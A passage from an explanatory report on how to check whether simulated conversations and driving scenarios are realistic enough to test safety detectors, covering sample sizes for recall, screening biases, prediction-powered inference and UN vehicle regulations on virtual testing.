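Another weakness of the procedure is that it considers each measure separately. Wu and colleagues warn that this can make the test too strict, but it can also make it too lenient. A synthetic set might have the right shares of fast approaches and hard-braking leaders but never combine the two.

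### The same test for simulated conversations

Suppose a developer wants to test a classifier that flags users at risk of suicide. How openly people reveal the risk is an obvious measure to choose. Clinicians could sort 200 real conversations and a large simulated set into types, without knowing which are real. The developer decides in advance that errors in the mix of types may change the measured recall by at most three percentage points. (All the figures are invented.)

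| How the user reveals the risk | Real share | Simulated share | Recall on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| states it outright | 50% | 70% | 98% |
| hints at it | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| hints, then denies it | 15% | 5% | 40% |

The classifier's overall recall is 83.0% with the real mix and 90.6% with the simulated one, a gap of 7.6 points. If we treat the recall on each type as known, the margin of error from having only 200 real conversations is about 2.7 points. The gap is therefore between about 5 and 10 points, and the simulator fails.

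The tolerance also determines how many real conversations the developer needs. With only 100, the margin would be 3.9 points, so the developer could not show that the simulator's error was below three points, even if its mix were exactly right.

Passing this test would show only that the mix is right. To check whether simulated hints are as hard to catch as real ones, the developer could run a second equivalence test on the classifier's scores for each type of hint. Some measures will have no real data. Wu (2026), in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, expects reference sets to cover only some of the parameters that an assessment needs, and the same is probably true for conversations.

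### How many real failures a check needs

The most direct check is to run the detector on real failures. If its true recall is $r$, it will catch all of $n$ independent failures with probability $r^n$. To support a recall of at least $r$ with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

$$r^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

For a recall of 95%, $n$ is 59. A single miss raises the number.

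| Misses | Failures needed to support 95% recall | Failures needed to support 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Even a good detector may fail the smallest version of this test. A detector with a true recall of 97% would catch all 59 failures only about one time in six, so a developer should plan to include more failures and set the number in advance.

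The failures must also be independent. Fifty-nine conversations with six people provide much less evidence than conversations with 59 people, because someone who hides their distress once will probably do so again. Fifty-nine failures also support only an overall figure. If the developer wants the same assurance for a type of failure that makes up a tenth of the total, it will need about 590 failures to get 59 of that type.

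If one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, a reviewer would have to read about 590,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 59 failures. At two minutes each, that would take one person roughly ten years of full-time work.

### Cheaper ways to find real failures

Developers can look where failures are more common, but every shortcut affects which failures they find.

| Source of real failures | Likely bias |
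|---|---|
| the detector's own alarms | leaves out everything it misses, so its recall looks perfect |
| another detector's alarms | leaves out the failures that both detectors miss |
| complaints and incident reports | favours failures that somebody noticed |
| a service where they are common | its users may describe their problems differently |

The last of these can greatly reduce the number of conversations to read. About 1% of conversations on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so finding 59 cases would mean reading about 5,900 conversations. But people who chose a mental-health service may be more open about their distress than people who mention it while asking a general chatbot for help with homework.

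Using a second detector as a screen is the most flexible shortcut, but bias is hard to rule out. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 failures. A screening model flags 20,000 conversations, and reviewers who read all of them find 90 failures. The detector under test caught 80 of those, which suggests a recall of 89%. The reviewers also read 10,000 of the other 980,000 conversations to look for failures the screen missed, and find none.

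Finding no failures in 10,000 unflagged conversations is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the detector would have missed 294 failures across all the unflagged conversations, and its recall would be only 21%. Its true recall in this example is at least 80%, but the reviewers can't know that.

Two screening models can help estimate how many failures remain undetected. If one finds 80 failures, the other finds 75, and 60 of these are the same, the second found three quarters of the first one's failures. If it also found three quarters of all failures, there are 100 in total, including 5 that neither model found. This calculation assumes that the two models' misses are unrelated. Language models tend to miss the same failures, which would make the estimated total too low and the detector's estimated recall too high.

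### Correcting many results with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few careful measurements with many cheap ones. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that the method uses a small set of true labels to estimate how wrong the cheap labels are, then corrects for it. Let $f$ be the cheap label and $y$ the true one. The estimate is

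$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{many cheap labels}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction from a few true ones}}$$

Suppose a language-model judge reads 100,000 real replies from a chatbot and labels 4.0% as harmful. Clinicians read a random 1,000 of them and label 6.0% as harmful, while the judge labels 4.5% of the same 1,000. The judge is 1.5 points too low on this sample, so adding 1.5 points to its 4.0% gives a corrected estimate of 5.5%. If the clinicians flagged 20 replies that the judge missed, and the judge flagged 5 that the clinicians considered harmless, the margin of error is about 1.0 point. The clinicians' labels alone would have given 6.0% with a margin of 1.5 points.

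The method requires both sets of replies to come from the same population, so it can correct for a bad judge of real conversations but doesn't automatically correct for unrealistic simulated users. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that simply pooling real and synthetic samples often produces very biased estimates. It proposes generating each synthetic sample from a particular real text, so researchers can measure how closely the two are related.

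A developer could apply this idea to a detector by simulating a counterpart for each of 60 real users at risk. Suppose the detector catches 48 of the real users (80%) and 54 of their counterparts (90%), so simulation overstates recall by ten points. If the detector then catches 85% of a much larger set of users simulated in the same way from the same population, the developer would subtract those ten points to get a corrected recall of 75%.

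The correction is more useful the more often the detector gives the same answer for a person and their simulated counterpart. If its answers differ for 10 of the 60 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, no better than with the 60 real users alone. If they differ only for the six pairs that account for the gap, the margin falls to about eight points. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* similarly finds that synthetic data make estimates more precise when errors in the synthetic data predict errors in the real data.

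The correction also cannot account for failure types missing from the real sample. A type that makes up 2% of failures has about a 30% chance of being absent from 60 cases.

How developers choose the real cases also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. Testers who find a failure and then look for similar ones break that assumption, so they need one of the newer methods designed for this kind of sampling. The correction still needs people to label real cases. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which uses a similar correction to evaluate rankings, calls this reliance on human labels a major drawback.

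### What vehicle regulators ask for

Vehicle regulators already have rules about when to believe a simulation. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes an annex on the credibility of virtual testing. It says that a manufacturer should:

- record the data used to validate the simulation and the procedure used to calibrate it
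- find out which parameters affect the results most
- justify the tolerance between simulated and real results for the purpose of the test
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where necessary.

An assessor audits the documents and may test the simulation tools independently. If virtual and physical results don't match well enough, the assessor can ask the manufacturer to repeat the tests. The annex mostly uses "should" and "recommended", and it leaves the manufacturer to propose and defend a tolerance.

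Physical tests of this kind are good for checking simulated sensors and brakes, but poor for checking simulated people. In the regulation's track test for cut-ins, the other car must stay within 0.2 m of a set path, and in the pedestrian test a dummy crosses at 5 km/h. A simulation could match both tests even if its drivers and pedestrians behaved nothing like real ones. AI testers would make a comparable mistake if they checked that the chat software works the same way in a test as in use, and concluded from this that the simulated users are realistic.

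A UN forum approved stricter rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria. They will also have to monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road, which should eventually supply real failures to compare with simulated ones.

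UN Regulation No. 185 was still not in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. A notification dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

A Japanese delegate described the new draft rules as relying less on fixed pass marks than on audits, monitoring and a safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe. The description appears in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a paragraph that requires assessors to check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to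 support the safety case. Delegates are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones under other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the unresolved issues include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

One researcher, Caban, has suggested that raters' chance-corrected agreement in AI evaluations should reach 0.70 when they score safety and 0.80 when the scores decide whether a system is released. These thresholds are not an official standard. The clinicians who rated chatbots in the VERA-MH study reached 0.77, so even experts may struggle to reach the higher threshold.

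Caban also proposes a minimum of 0.70 for the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely success rates with simulated users match those with real ones. A limit on the difference between the two rates, in percentage points, would be safer, because the correlation can be high even when the simulator makes large errors. If real success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, a simulator that is typically wrong by 15 points on each task would still score about 0.9.

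### What a test report should state

A developer could report the results for the crisis classifier in a table like this one, again with invented figures.

| How the user reveals the risk | Real cases caught | Recall supported at 95% confidence | Recall with three simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| states it outright | 59 of 59 | at least 95% | 97%, 98%, 99% |
| hints at it | 24 of 30 | at least 64% | 78%, 85%, 91% |
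| uses a private code | no real cases | unknown | 40%, 62%, 85% |

Listing recall by crash type would have helped in Olleja and colleagues' study of emergency brakes. The generated crashes included no catch-up crashes, the most common type in reality. That type's row would have been empty, so readers could have seen that the brake's 97% score shouldn't be applied to all crashes.

Testing a detector with several simulators shows how much its score depends on the simulator. Yan and colleagues tested an automated vehicle in both SUMO and their own data-driven environment, and it would have looked perfectly safe if they had used only SUMO. Agreement between simulators is less informative because, as Zerhoudi found, they can share errors.

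The report should also list which outputs the developers fitted to real data and which they held out. For the Michigan group's simulated Mcity, such a list would have shown readers that the crash rate was fitted, so its close match with the real rate was not an independent test. Developers can also hold out a condition instead of data, as in ConvApparel's test with a deliberately bad assistant.
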